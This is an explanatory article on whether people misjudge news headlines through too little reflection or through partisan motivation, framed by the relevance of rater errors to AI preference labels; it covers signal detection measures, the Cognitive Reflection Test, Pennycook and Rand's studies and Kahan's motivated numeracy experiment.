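# Lack of reflection or partisan motivation: why people misjudge information and AI model outputs

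## How errors in judging information are measured

People often believe false claims, and they also reject true ones. Psychologists disagree about why. Some blame too little thinking, where a person gets a quick sense that a claim is right or wrong and never checks. Others blame motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion as well as by the wish to be right. On that view, a Democrat believes a damaging story about a Republican partly because she wants it to be true. A third group thinks that partisans differ mostly in what they believed before they read the claim, and that someone can reject a surprising story without wanting it to be false.

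A rater is a person, usually paid, who judges claims or the outputs of an AI model. A preference label records which of two outputs the rater thinks is better. Developers train models on these labels, so a rater's mistakes can carry over into a model's answers. To reduce these mistakes, developers need to know whether the rater thought too little, favoured a side or started from different beliefs.

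Most of the evidence on the dispute comes from experiments with news headlines.

### The headline task

In the usual experiment, people read a series of headlines and judge each one true or false. Half of the headlines are true and half are false, and within each half, equal numbers favour Democrats and Republicans. A headline is congenial if it favours the reader's side and uncongenial if it favours the other side, so the same headline can be congenial for one participant and uncongenial for another.

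Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, ran the task with 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans recruited online. Each person read 80 headlines, 20 from each group, in plain black text on a white background, and judged whether each claim was true or false to the best of their knowledge. Other teams present the headlines as Facebook posts, with a picture and the name of a source. The task can also be used without political parties. In a second study, Hubeny and colleagues grouped people by their attitude to COVID-19 vaccines and gave them statements for and against the vaccines.

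Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, chose headlines from a bank of 225 that other researchers had already tested. The true ones came from mainstream outlets, and fact-checking sites such as Snopes had found the others false. The team removed headlines that nearly everyone had judged correctly or nearly everyone had judged wrongly. People in the earlier test had also rated, on a seven-point scale, how good each headline would be for either party if it were entirely accurate, and the team removed those near the middle because they showed little party lean. After a new test with 150 people, they also dropped headlines that many participants recognised. Each participant in the study saw 32 of the remaining 64 headlines and earned a bonus of five pence for every correct answer.

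The choice of headlines affects what a score means. If the pro-Democratic headlines in a set are more believable than the pro-Republican ones, every Democrat who takes the test will look slightly more partisan than they are, and every Republican slightly less. With equal numbers from both parties, this distortion roughly cancels out in the average, but it remains in each person's score.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 31 American experiments of this kind, with 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people. Participants were right 67.87% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did about equally well on true and false headlines.

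### Quick thinking, deliberate thinking and the Cognitive Reflection Test

Researchers who blame too little thinking usually start from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. Intuitive thinking is fast and takes almost no effort. Deliberate thinking is slow, and a person has to choose to do it and keep at it. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) illustrates the difference with two examples. People recognise their maths teacher's face at once, whatever their mood or intelligence, but to find the square root of 19,163 they have to know a method and work through it. Many researchers call the two kinds System 1 and System 2, and others call them Type 1 and Type 2.

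Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, point out that intuitive judgements are accurate most of the time and that deliberate ones can also be wrong. Intuition leads to errors when the quick answer is tempting but false. For example, a headline may feel true because the reader has seen it before or because it fits her opinion of a politician. If she relies on that feeling alone, she has no protection against false headlines that feel true for the same reasons.

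Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a first, intuitive answer before accepting it. Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) measures it with three problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

Most people think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat, which costs $1.00 more, would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20 instead of $1.10. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, and the two together cost 2x + 1.00. Setting that equal to 1.10 gives x = 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents.

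In the other two problems, too, a wrong answer comes to mind first. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and people must work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people must work out when it covered half the lake. The tempting answer is day 24, but the correct answer is day 47.

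Frederick had some evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. People who got the bat-and-ball problem right had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, and he never saw the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Apparently the first group hadn't noticed that there was an error to catch. When he changed the problem so that no answer came to mind immediately (a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel), people did much better, even though the arithmetic is a bit harder.

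Shane Frederick gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 3,428 people, most of them students. A third solved none of the three problems, and 17% solved all of them. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, only 48% solved all three.

In misinformation research, the CRT score is the number of right answers, and researchers compare it with how well the same people judge headlines. Since Frederick's problems need some arithmetic, many teams add or substitute items that need none. In one of these, people say what place they would be in after passing the runner in second place. The right answer is second, not first. Researchers still disagree about what the test measures.

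### Why the percentage correct is not enough

People can get an answer right in the headline task for two different reasons, as Batailler, Brannon and colleagues explain in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. They may be able to tell true from false, or they may tend to give one of the two answers. Counting right answers, the obvious way to score the task, doesn't separate these reasons. Someone who calls every headline false will get all the false ones right, and will seem like a perfect judge if a researcher looks only at false headlines.

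This has misled people in practice. Sultan and colleagues mention a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham of training meant to help people spot misinformation. After the training, participants caught more false headlines, but they had also become more inclined to call any headline false and were no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Including true headlines helps, since the person who rejects everything now scores 50%. It doesn't solve the problem, for two reasons.

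The share of headlines a reader judges correctly depends on how many of them are true. A reader who believes everything would get 50% right in an experiment with equal numbers of true and false headlines, but 90% right in a news feed where nine in ten stories were true. Almost all the experiments use an equal split, which, as Sultan and colleagues note, is not what people see online.

The other reason, which matters more for the dispute over partisanship, is that much of a reader's partisanship can cancel out of the total. A reader who is too quick to accept headlines that favor her side will wrongly accept some false ones, but she will also correctly accept more of the true ones. If she is too quick to reject headlines that favor the other side, she will wrongly reject some true ones but correctly reject more of the false ones.

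### Truth sensitivity, acceptance threshold and partisan bias

Researchers use signal detection theory to measure a reader's ability to tell true headlines from false ones separately from her overall tendency to call headlines true. The theory was first developed to study how well people tell a faint signal from background noise. It assumes that each headline seems more or less believable to the reader. True headlines seem more believable on average, but plotting how believable each kind seems to her gives two bell curves that partly overlap. The reader has a cut-off somewhere on this scale, and she calls everything above it true and everything below it false.

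Two numbers describe her judgments. Truth sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The acceptance threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Researchers can't see the curves, but they can calculate both numbers from H, the share of true claims she accepts, and FA (for "false alarms"), the share of false claims she accepts.

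d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into standard-deviation units on a bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, a share of 84% becomes roughly 1, and 16% becomes roughly −1. A reader who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0, which is what guessing would give. A positive c means that she leans towards "false" and a negative c that she leans towards "true". (Some papers turn the sign round. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, a positive response bias is a leaning towards "true".)

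If a reader accepts all or none of the headlines in a group, z is infinite. Hubeny and colleagues handled this with a standard correction that replaces a share of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of headlines in the group. With 20 headlines, that is 0.025. The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, but other versions of the theory cover cases where they aren't.

Partisan bias needs one more step. Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation*, define it as a lower acceptance threshold for congenial information than for uncongenial information. So researchers calculate c separately for the two kinds and subtract:

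partisan bias = c (uncongenial) − c (congenial)

A score of 0 means that the reader holds both sides to the same standard. A positive score means that a claim from the other side has to be more convincing before she accepts it.

In the political study by Hubeny and colleagues, people accepted 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones. The average d′ was 0.52, the average c was 0.38 and the average partisan bias was 0.66. Participants had trouble telling true headlines from false ones, were suspicious in general, and were much more suspicious of the other party's headlines than of their own party's. These values vary between studies. In the vaccine study, the average d′ was 1.21, more than twice as high. The overall threshold also varies. Sultan and colleagues found no general leaning towards judging headlines true or false across their 31 experiments, but participants in single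 experiments leaned clearly one way or the other, perhaps because of the headlines chosen or because they knew that the study was about misinformation.

### A worked example

Take three invented readers who do the task with 80 headlines, 20 in each group.

Reader A accepts 14 of the congenial true headlines and 8 of the congenial false ones. Her H is 0.70 and her FA is 0.40, with z values of 0.52 and −0.25, so her d′ is about 0.78 and her c is about −0.14. She accepts 10 of the uncongenial true headlines and 4 of the uncongenial false ones. For these, her H is 0.50 and her FA is 0.20, with z values of 0 and −0.84, so her d′ is 0.84 and her c is 0.42. Her partisan bias is the difference between the two c values, 0.42 − (−0.14) = 0.56, which is a little below the average that Hubeny and colleagues found.

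Reader B accepts 13 true and 7 false headlines on each side. Her d′ is 0.77, her c is 0 for both sides, and her partisan bias is 0.

Reader C has exactly the same two thresholds as A but discriminates better, with a d′ of 1.5 on both sides. Her expected responses can be calculated by rearranging the formulas to get z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. The results are expected numbers, so they come out as fractions.

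| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial true headlines accepted (of 20) | 14 | 13 | 16.2 |
| Congenial false headlines accepted (of 20) | 8 | 7 | 5.4 |
| Uncongenial true headlines accepted (of 20) | 10 | 13 | 12.6 |
| Uncongenial false headlines accepted (of 20) | 4 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Errors (of 80) | 28 | 28 | about 19 |
| d′, congenial and uncongenial | 0.78 and 0.84 | 0.77 and 0.77 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
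| c, congenial and uncongenial | −0.14 and 0.42 | 0 and 0 | −0.14 and 0.42 |
| Partisan bias | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |

A and B each make 28 errors, so the percentage correct (65% for both) doesn't distinguish them. But 18 of A's errors favour her own party, because she believes 8 false headlines that favour it and rejects 10 true ones that favour the other party. B's errors are evenly split, with 14 favouring each party.

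C makes about nine fewer errors than A, so scoring the test by right answers correctly ranks her as the better judge. But she is no less partisan, since about 13 of her 19 errors still help her own side, a slightly larger proportion than A's.

Reflection and partisanship can act on different quantities, so evidence for one need not be evidence against the other. Batailler and colleagues describe what each account predicts. If reflection helps people tell true from false, those with higher CRT scores should have a higher d′. If people favour their own side, c should be lower for congenial headlines than for uncongenial ones, whatever happens to d′. A third account, motivated reflection, combines the two and holds that people use their reasoning skill to defend what they want to believe. If so, the gap in c between congenial and uncongenial headlines should be wider among people with high CRT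 scores.

The gap in thresholds isn't enough to identify its cause, however. Batailler and colleagues note that a purely cognitive account predicts the same gap as a motivational one, since people may treat a claim's fit with their existing beliefs as a sign that it is true. A Republican who rejects a true story about a Republican senator could be protecting his party or relying on what he has previously heard about her, and his threshold (c) would be the same in either case.

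## The case for too little reflection

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people believe false news mainly because they don't stop to think about it. On this view, most people would rather be right than wrong and usually know enough to see that a typical fake headline is unlikely. In *Why Do People Fall for Fake News* (2022), an essay for newspaper readers, Pennycook and Rand write that reason often, perhaps usually, helps people form accurate beliefs.

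Reflection can help people spot false headlines only if the headlines have something visibly wrong with them. *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) argues that they often do, because the people who invent them want them to spread on social media. A wilder story attracts more attention but is harder to believe if you think about it.

*The Psychology of Fake News* (2021), a review by the same two researchers, describes several cues that readers rely on when they don't stop to think. Seeing a fake headline just once makes people more likely to believe it later, even if it is extremely implausible or goes against their party. People are also more likely to believe information from sources they trust. Participants told to rely on their emotions believed more of the false headlines but no more of the true ones.

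### The experiments in "Lazy, not biased"

Pennycook and Rand tested their view against motivated reflection, the claim that more reflective people show more partisan bias. Dan Kahan, a law professor, and others had found that people who reason better disagree more along party lines about climate change and gun control. If fake news works the same way, a reflective Democrat should be good at talking herself into a false story about Donald Trump, and so should believe it more than a less reflective Democrat does.

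The 802 people who completed the first study, in January 2017, were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They saw 15 false headlines from Snopes and 15 true ones from mainstream outlets, laid out as Facebook posts. Five headlines of each kind favoured Democrats, five favoured Republicans and five had nothing to do with politics. According to one false headline, Hillary Clinton had been drunk on election night and got physical with two of her staff. A separate group of 195 people rated the false and true political headlines as equally partisan.

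Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale, from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". They then took a seven-item CRT made up of Frederick's three problems, reworded, and four that need no arithmetic. Pennycook and Rand grouped participants by whether they would pick Clinton or Trump if they had to choose.

The second study brought the total to 3,446 workers by adding 2,644 from the control groups of five earlier experiments on fact-checking. More than half of those added were invited because they had previously described themselves as conservative. They rated 12 false and 12 true political headlines in the summer of 2017.

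The table shows the correlation between CRT scores and belief in each kind of headline. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative number in the "false" columns means high scorers believed false headlines less. The last column for each side shows the correlation between CRT scores and truth sensitivity, which Pennycook and Rand call discernment and calculate in much the same way as d′.

| | Congenial, false | Congenial, true | Congenial, truth sensitivity | Uncongenial, false | Uncongenial, true | Uncongenial, truth sensitivity |
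|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Clinton supporters | −.25 | .13 | .28 | −.16 | −.03 | .10 |
| Study 1, Trump supporters | −.08 | .16 | .20 | −.12 | .15 | .23 |
| Study 2, Clinton supporters | −.20 | .08 | .23 | −.21 | .04 | .19 |
| Study 2, Trump supporters | −.14 | .04 | .15 | −.17 | −.01 | .15 |

Motivated reflection, as Pennycook and Rand understand it, predicts positive numbers in the first column, but all four are negative. All but the weakest, −.08 for Trump supporters in the first study, are statistically distinguishable from zero. In every group, high scorers were also better at telling true from false on both sides.

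The results for true headlines are weaker, with only four of the eight correlations clearly above zero. So reflective people differed from others mainly in rejecting false headlines. They weren't just suspicious of everything, because then they would have rejected more of the true headlines too.

The advantage also doesn't seem to come from having seen the stories before. When Pennycook and Rand removed the headlines that participants recognised, the overall correlation between CRT score and truth sensitivity in the first study was .24, compared with .27 for the full set. The association also remained after they controlled for age, gender, education and conservatism.

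These effects are modest. A correlation of .27 means that CRT scores account for about 7% of the variation in truth sensitivity between people. The correlation also doesn't show that reflection causes the better judgements; experiments that make people think longer test that more directly. The CRT partly measures skill with numbers and general ability, so high scorers may be better at thinking and not just more willing to do it. Pennycook and Rand accept that they can't tell from their data which of these matters, but they cite other research in which CRT scores still predicted beliefs after accounting for ability.

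### How plausibility comes in

If reflection helps people notice when a claim is implausible, it should matter most for implausible headlines. Pennycook and Rand tested this by calculating the correlation between CRT score and perceived accuracy for each of the 44 political headlines from the two studies. They did so separately for Clinton and Trump supporters, which gave 88 correlations. They then compared these with ratings from the earlier test group, whose members had judged how likely each headline was to be true on a seven-point scale.

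The more plausible a headline had seemed to the test group, the more positively belief in it correlated with CRT score. This relationship was strong among both Clinton supporters (r = .80) and Trump supporters (r = .82). High scorers tended to believe implausible headlines less than low scorers did, and plausible ones more. How strongly a headline favoured one party made no significant difference in this analysis.

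Reflective people seem to use plausibility as a guide to truth. This worked well in these studies, where most of the false headlines were implausible and the true ones were more plausible. It would work badly for a carefully written falsehood or a surprising truth, but the studies provide little evidence about either. The set contained few highly plausible headlines, and when Pennycook and Rand looked only at those above the midpoint of the scale, the relationship dropped to .30 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

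In an appendix to the paper, Pennycook and Rand complicate the result for partisanship by analysing individual ratings instead of averages for each headline. Plausibility again mattered far more than party. But among Trump supporters, a headline's party lean made a small, statistically significant difference to the effect of reflection. Supporters with higher reflection scores tended to believe the most pro-Republican headlines slightly more and the most pro-Democratic ones less. This is the direction that motivated reflection predicts, although the shift was only about a quarter as large as the one for plausibility.

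### What the result leaves open

If reflection raised truth sensitivity but had no effect on partisan bias, high scorers would still believe fewer congenial false headlines, because they would be better at spotting false headlines, congenial or not. The negative correlations in the first column are therefore compatible with partisan bias being the same at every level of reflection.

They are even compatible with one that grows. The three readers below are invented, and their thresholds lie at equal distances on either side of zero. The percentages come from the signal detection formulas given earlier.

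| | d′ | Partisan bias | Congenial false headlines accepted | Uncongenial false headlines accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low CRT score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 46% | 24% |
| High CRT score, same bias | 1.6 | 0.6 | 31% | 14% |
| High CRT score, larger bias | 1.6 | 1.0 | 38% | 10% |

The third reader is more partisan than the first, but she believes fewer false headlines that favour her own side. Someone who looked only at those headlines would conclude that reflection had made her less partisan. Pennycook and Rand's result still counts against a strong form of motivated reflection, in which reflective people become so biased that they believe more falsehoods favouring their own side than anyone else does. To test the weaker form, researchers need to compare thresholds for the two sides at different CRT scores.

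The correlations in the 2019 paper give a rough idea of how the gap between the two sides varies with score. In the larger second study, they are similar for congenial and uncongenial headlines, so the gap was probably about as wide among high scorers as among low scorers.

Pennycook and Rand's second argument was against partisan motivation in general. In both studies, people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines fitted their politics. Pennycook and Rand reasoned that people should have been worse at this if partisan loyalty were impairing their judgement.

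Bertram Gawronski, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, rejects this argument in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News* (2021). He points out that partisan bias can leave truth sensitivity unchanged because it prevents as many errors as it adds. The bias shows up instead in overall belief, which is clearly higher for congenial headlines. Gawronski notes that in the data Pennycook and Rand themselves pooled from 14 studies, this difference is larger than the effect of reflection on truth sensitivity.

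Pennycook and Rand agree with Gawronski that people are more likely to believe news that favors their own party, but they doubt that motivation is the reason, since Democrats and Republicans may have different ideas of what is plausible. In their reply to him, *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news* (2021), they point out that he accepts both this possibility and the link between reflection and truth sensitivity. They still disagree with him about how much the partisan gap helps explain why people fall for false news.

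### Sharing without thinking about accuracy

People sometimes share stories they wouldn't believe if they thought about them. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found that whether a headline was true had a large effect on how accurate people thought it was, but little effect on whether they would share it. The researchers attribute this to inattention, arguing that people care about accuracy but have other things on their minds on social media, such as whether a post is funny or what their friends will think of it.

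To see how much inattention matters, the researchers asked some participants to rate the accuracy of each headline just before deciding whether to share it. These people shared 51% fewer false headlines than participants who only decided whether to share. In their 2021 review, Pennycook and Rand attribute that drop to inattention. They divide the rest of the original total into headlines people shared because they believed them (33%) and headlines people shared despite having just rated them inaccurate (16%). Rand told MIT News that most people aren't knowingly passing on falsehoods without caring.

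The 51% may overestimate inattention. Someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false might feel awkward about sharing it a moment later, even if she would have knowingly shared it in private. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* reports that framing changed how well people separated accurate from inaccurate information when deciding what to share, but not when judging accuracy. Part of the difference between believing and sharing may therefore come from the questionnaire.

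*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes a way to test whether people share falsehoods through inattention or on purpose. A reminder about accuracy should make people share fewer falsehoods if they had forgotten to think about accuracy, but it should have no effect if they already know that a story is false and share it to cause trouble.

Inattention also matters when interpreting the headline experiments. Researchers ask participants directly whether a claim is accurate, which may make them more careful and less partisan than they are elsewhere. Pennycook and Rand raise this possibility in their 2019 paper and credit Kahan with suggesting it.

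### Evidence beyond American fake news

Most of this research used American participants and stories that were plainly false. In *Beyond "fake news"* (2021), Ross, Rand and Pennycook tested 1,973 Americans and added hyperpartisan headlines, which cover real events in a misleading, one-sided way. Pennycook and Rand's review reports that reflective people are also better at telling such headlines from mainstream news.

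*Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports the broadest international test. The participants were 34,286 social media users, recruited in early 2021 in countries including Argentina, China, Egypt, India, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. Everyone saw 10 true and 10 false headlines about COVID-19. About a quarter of participants (8,527) rated the headlines' accuracy, and the rest decided whether they would share them.

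People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true from false in all 16 countries, though the effect was small. On average, a CRT score one standard deviation higher went with a gap between ratings of true and false claims that was 3.4 percentage points wider. People who said they liked thinking analytically also did better (3.7 points), as did people who passed more attention checks (4.0 points).

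Motivation also mattered. The gap was 4.9 points wider among people who said that accuracy was important to them when sharing, a larger difference than for the CRT. So even in a study by researchers who favour the reflection view, wanting to be right predicted good judgement at least as well as a habit of checking one's answers. The two may go together, since someone who cares about accuracy has more reason to stop and think.

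The study provides little evidence about partisan bias, because Arechar and colleagues chose COVID-19 headlines that would make sense everywhere and didn't sort them by whether they suited participants' politics. Participants in some countries were also much better educated than the general population. The results support the link between reflection and truth sensitivity outside the United States, but only for one topic and for claims that were clearly true or clearly false.

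The link is less certain for statements by politicians. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* tested these in a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before data collection. People were much more likely to believe statements that matched their politics, and only slightly better at judging whether those statements were true. Higher CRT scores went with more scepticism, but their link with truth sensitivity was positive but unreliable, according to the abstract reproduced in Perez Santangelo and Solovey's *Author Correction* (2024). Perhaps a politician's false statement is harder to catch by thinking alone because it usually sounds plausible.

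Kwek, Peh and colleagues (2023), in *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, reviewed 87 articles and concluded that analytical thinking protects people only when they use it to find out what is true. A person can also think hard about how to defend a story she likes, and her score on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) doesn't show whether she is doing that or looking for the truth.

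### What the view predicts

If Pennycook and Rand are right, getting people to think more should make them better at telling true claims from false ones, whether or not the claims favor their side. The benefit should be largest for claims that look wrong on inspection. It should shrink or disappear for plausible falsehoods, and reflective people might even do worse than others on truths that sound unlikely.

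Reflection should also help less where people's background knowledge is wrong. Pennycook and Rand give climate change as an example in their review. Someone who has heard for years that the science is a hoax can think carefully about a new claim and still reach the wrong answer, because she is checking it against false beliefs.

The prediction about partisan bias is less clear. The 2019 paper suggests that the gap between congenial and uncongenial claims comes from prior beliefs about what is plausible, and that thinking helps people override those beliefs. In that case, partisan bias should be smaller among people with high CRT scores, whereas motivated reflection predicts a larger bias. If the bias is the same at every score, reflection makes people more accurate without reducing their partisan bias.

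## The case for partisan motivation

Psychologists debated whether wishes distort reasoning long before anyone studied fake news. In the 1970s, critics objected that people's prior beliefs could explain every result said to show motivated reasoning.

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, tried to get past this stalemate by asking how a wish could change a belief. She distinguished between reasoning with an accuracy goal, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, and reasoning with a directional goal, where the person wants a particular answer.

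In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal still try to be rational, and they believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, so they search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want. They accept that answer if they find enough support and give it up, often reluctantly, if they don't. They feel objective because they don't notice that their search was one-sided, or that they could have justified the opposite answer with other things they know.

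Several experiments that Kunda reviewed show that what people want to believe affects their judgment, but only within limits. In one, which she ran with Klein, participants expected to play a history quiz either with or against a man who had just answered every practice question correctly. Future opponents thought he was worse at history than future partners did, and were more willing to attribute his score to luck. But they still rated him above average, because they couldn't explain away a perfect score.

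The quiz avoids the critics' objection because the experimenters assigned people at random to be partners or opponents. The two groups had no reason to start with different beliefs about the man, so the difference in their ratings must come from what they wanted. Researchers who study politics can't assign people to a party at random.

Kunda tried to address the same problem in a study where random assignment was impossible. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men's consumption made no difference, although men presumably held much the same beliefs about caffeine as women. Kunda concluded that the women who consumed a lot doubted the article because they had something to lose if it was true.

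### Why loyalty to a group might distort reasoning

Kunda's participants mostly had personal reasons for wanting a particular conclusion, such as health or self-esteem. Dan Kahan, the law professor whose work Pennycook and Rand set out to test, applied the idea to group membership. In what he calls identity-protective cognition, people tend to interpret evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with those of the people they depend on.

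Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that partisan reasoning can be rational for the individual. If an ordinary voter is wrong about climate change, her mistake does her almost no harm, because her vote, her shopping and her conversations are too small to affect the climate. But if her friends, neighbours and colleagues treat the question as a test of loyalty, she could lose their trust and perhaps her job by disagreeing with them. She therefore has much more to gain from sharing their view than from being right.

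The same is true of everyone else, so a society in which each person reasons sensibly for herself may fail to agree on facts it needs for its safety. No single voter can improve the situation by changing her own mind. Kahan and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each farmer gains by grazing one more cow, but together they ruin the pasture.

The theory applies only to some topics. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and Kahan and colleagues think that on questions like this, people at every level of scientific knowledge generally reach views that fit the evidence. The problem arises when an answer comes to signal which group a person belongs to, as it has for climate change and gun control.

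The argument about incentives shows persuasively that people would benefit from agreeing with their group, or at least from appearing to. But someone could get most of that benefit by repeating the group's view in company and privately believing something else. Kahan's theory therefore also depends on the assumption that social pressure changes what people believe, even when they are alone. That assumption matters for the headline experiments because people answer them anonymously.

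### A weaker claim and a stronger one

Researchers often confuse two claims about partisan motivation. The weaker claim is that people's wishes affect what they accept, so a partisan needs less evidence to believe a story that favours her side. Kunda's work supports a general version of this claim, which does not imply that clever people are more biased than others.

The stronger claim is motivated reflection, and Kunda's account suggests why it might be true. If people need a justification to believe something, those who are good at finding justifications can keep more of the beliefs they like. Kunda made a similar suggestion, that people who want to be accurate and also want a particular answer might end up more biased, because the extra effort could help them justify that answer. She added that nobody had seriously tested this.

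Evidence that partisans too easily accept claims that suit their politics doesn't show that reflection makes their judgment worse, because they could do this even if reflection helped or had no effect.

Kahan tested the stronger claim with the Cognitive Reflection Test in *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection* (2013). Participants assessed a piece of evidence that contained no numbers and whose political implications were easy to miss. High scorers on the test were more likely than low scorers to accept or reject the evidence according to their politics. Kahan and colleagues interpret this to mean that reflective people were more likely to notice which side the evidence helped, and then used their reasoning skills to support or dismiss it.

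### The motivated numeracy experiment

The best-known evidence for motivated reflection comes from an experiment that Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Cantrell Dawson and Paul Slovic ran in spring 2013. The polling company YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults with an average age of 48. Of these, 36% called themselves Democrats, 28% Republicans and 30% independents.

Participants took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. It included the three problems from Frederick's CRT, so it partly measured cognitive reflection. The average score was 3.7. The researchers combined each person's party and ideology into a scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican.

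Each participant then solved one problem. In the skin-cream version, researchers give a new rash cream to some patients and not to others, then count how many in each group get better or worse. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reuses the problem and gives the counts. To get the right answer, participants had to work out the percentages in the last column themselves.

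| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. At first glance the cream seems to work, because nearly three times as many users got better as got worse (223 against 75), and more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107).

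Both comparisons are misleading. The first leaves out the patients who had no cream, most of whom also got better. The second doesn't account for the size of the groups, since 298 people used the cream and only 128 didn't. To solve the problem, participants had to compare the share who improved in each group. Patients who used the cream did worse, with 74.8% improving (223 of 298), compared with 83.6% of those who didn't use it (107 of 128). The researchers chose the numbers so that either shortcut would lead to the wrong answer.

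The gun-control version used the same numbers, but the rows were cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that hadn't, and the columns showed how many cities had less crime and how many had more. For half of the participants in each version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer. In the four resulting conditions, the data showed that the cream helped, that the cream harmed, that the ban reduced crime, or that the ban increased crime.

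Swapping the headings let the researchers separate the effects of arithmetic and politics. When the data show that the ban reduces crime, a liberal Democrat would dislike the answer she gets from a shortcut and like the correct one, which she gets by working through the numbers. A conservative Republican would have the opposite preferences. These preferences reverse when the headings are swapped.

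Kahan and colleagues expected numerate people to be more divided over the gun data than others. They thought numerate partisans would do the hard arithmetic when the quick answer was unwelcome, and settle for the quick answer when they liked it. If political disagreement comes from poor understanding of evidence, numerate people should instead be less divided.

### What happened

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong, which is worse than chance. In the skin-cream version, only 48% of participants in the top half for numeracy were right, but 75% of those who answered seven or more numeracy questions correctly solved it. Politics made no meaningful difference in this version. In the gun-control version, only 57% of the most numerate participants were right.

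The next table shows how the gun-control results varied with politics and numeracy. Low numeracy means three correct answers on the numeracy test, and high numeracy means seven. The chances of a right answer are calculated from the regression coefficients that Kahan and colleagues published. The gains are the ones they reported, in percentage points with 95% margins of error, and they differ slightly from the gains implied by the calculated chances because of rounding.

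| | Correct answer | Low numeracy | High numeracy | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | Ban reduces crime (congenial) | 40% | 72% | 32 (± 20) |
| Conservative Republican | Ban increases crime (congenial) | 63% | 86% | 21 (± 16) |
| Liberal Democrat | Ban increases crime (uncongenial) | 35% | 46% | 11 (± 20) |
| Conservative Republican | Ban reduces crime (uncongenial) | 19% | 20% | 3 (± 16) |

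Numeracy clearly helped people find the right answer when they liked that answer, but when they didn't, the gains were small and could have been due to chance. By the same coefficients, a high-numeracy person has about a 64% chance of solving the skin-cream problem. A numerate conservative did far worse than that when the data favoured the ban and far better when they didn't.

As a result, the most numerate partisans were the most divided. Among high-numeracy people, those who liked the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those who disliked it. Among low-numeracy people, the difference was 25 points.

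Kahan and colleagues also considered whether participants had picked their party's answer without looking at the data. If they had, low-numeracy partisans would have done as well as high-numeracy ones when the right answer matched their party's position, because picking a side takes no arithmetic. The low-numeracy partisans did much worse, so at least some of the high-numeracy ones must have done the calculation.

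### How much the experiment shows

The estimate of how much numeracy widened the partisan gap is imprecise. The difference between 45 and 25 is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. Although the full sample was large, few people scored seven or more on the numeracy test. If they were about a tenth of the sample, there were roughly 110 of them, spread over four conditions and two political sides, or about 14 in each group. The regression uses everyone's answers, which helps, but its estimates for the most numerate people partly depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Replications have had mixed results. Yu and Opfer, for example, found the pattern when they grouped people by their prior attitude to gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity.

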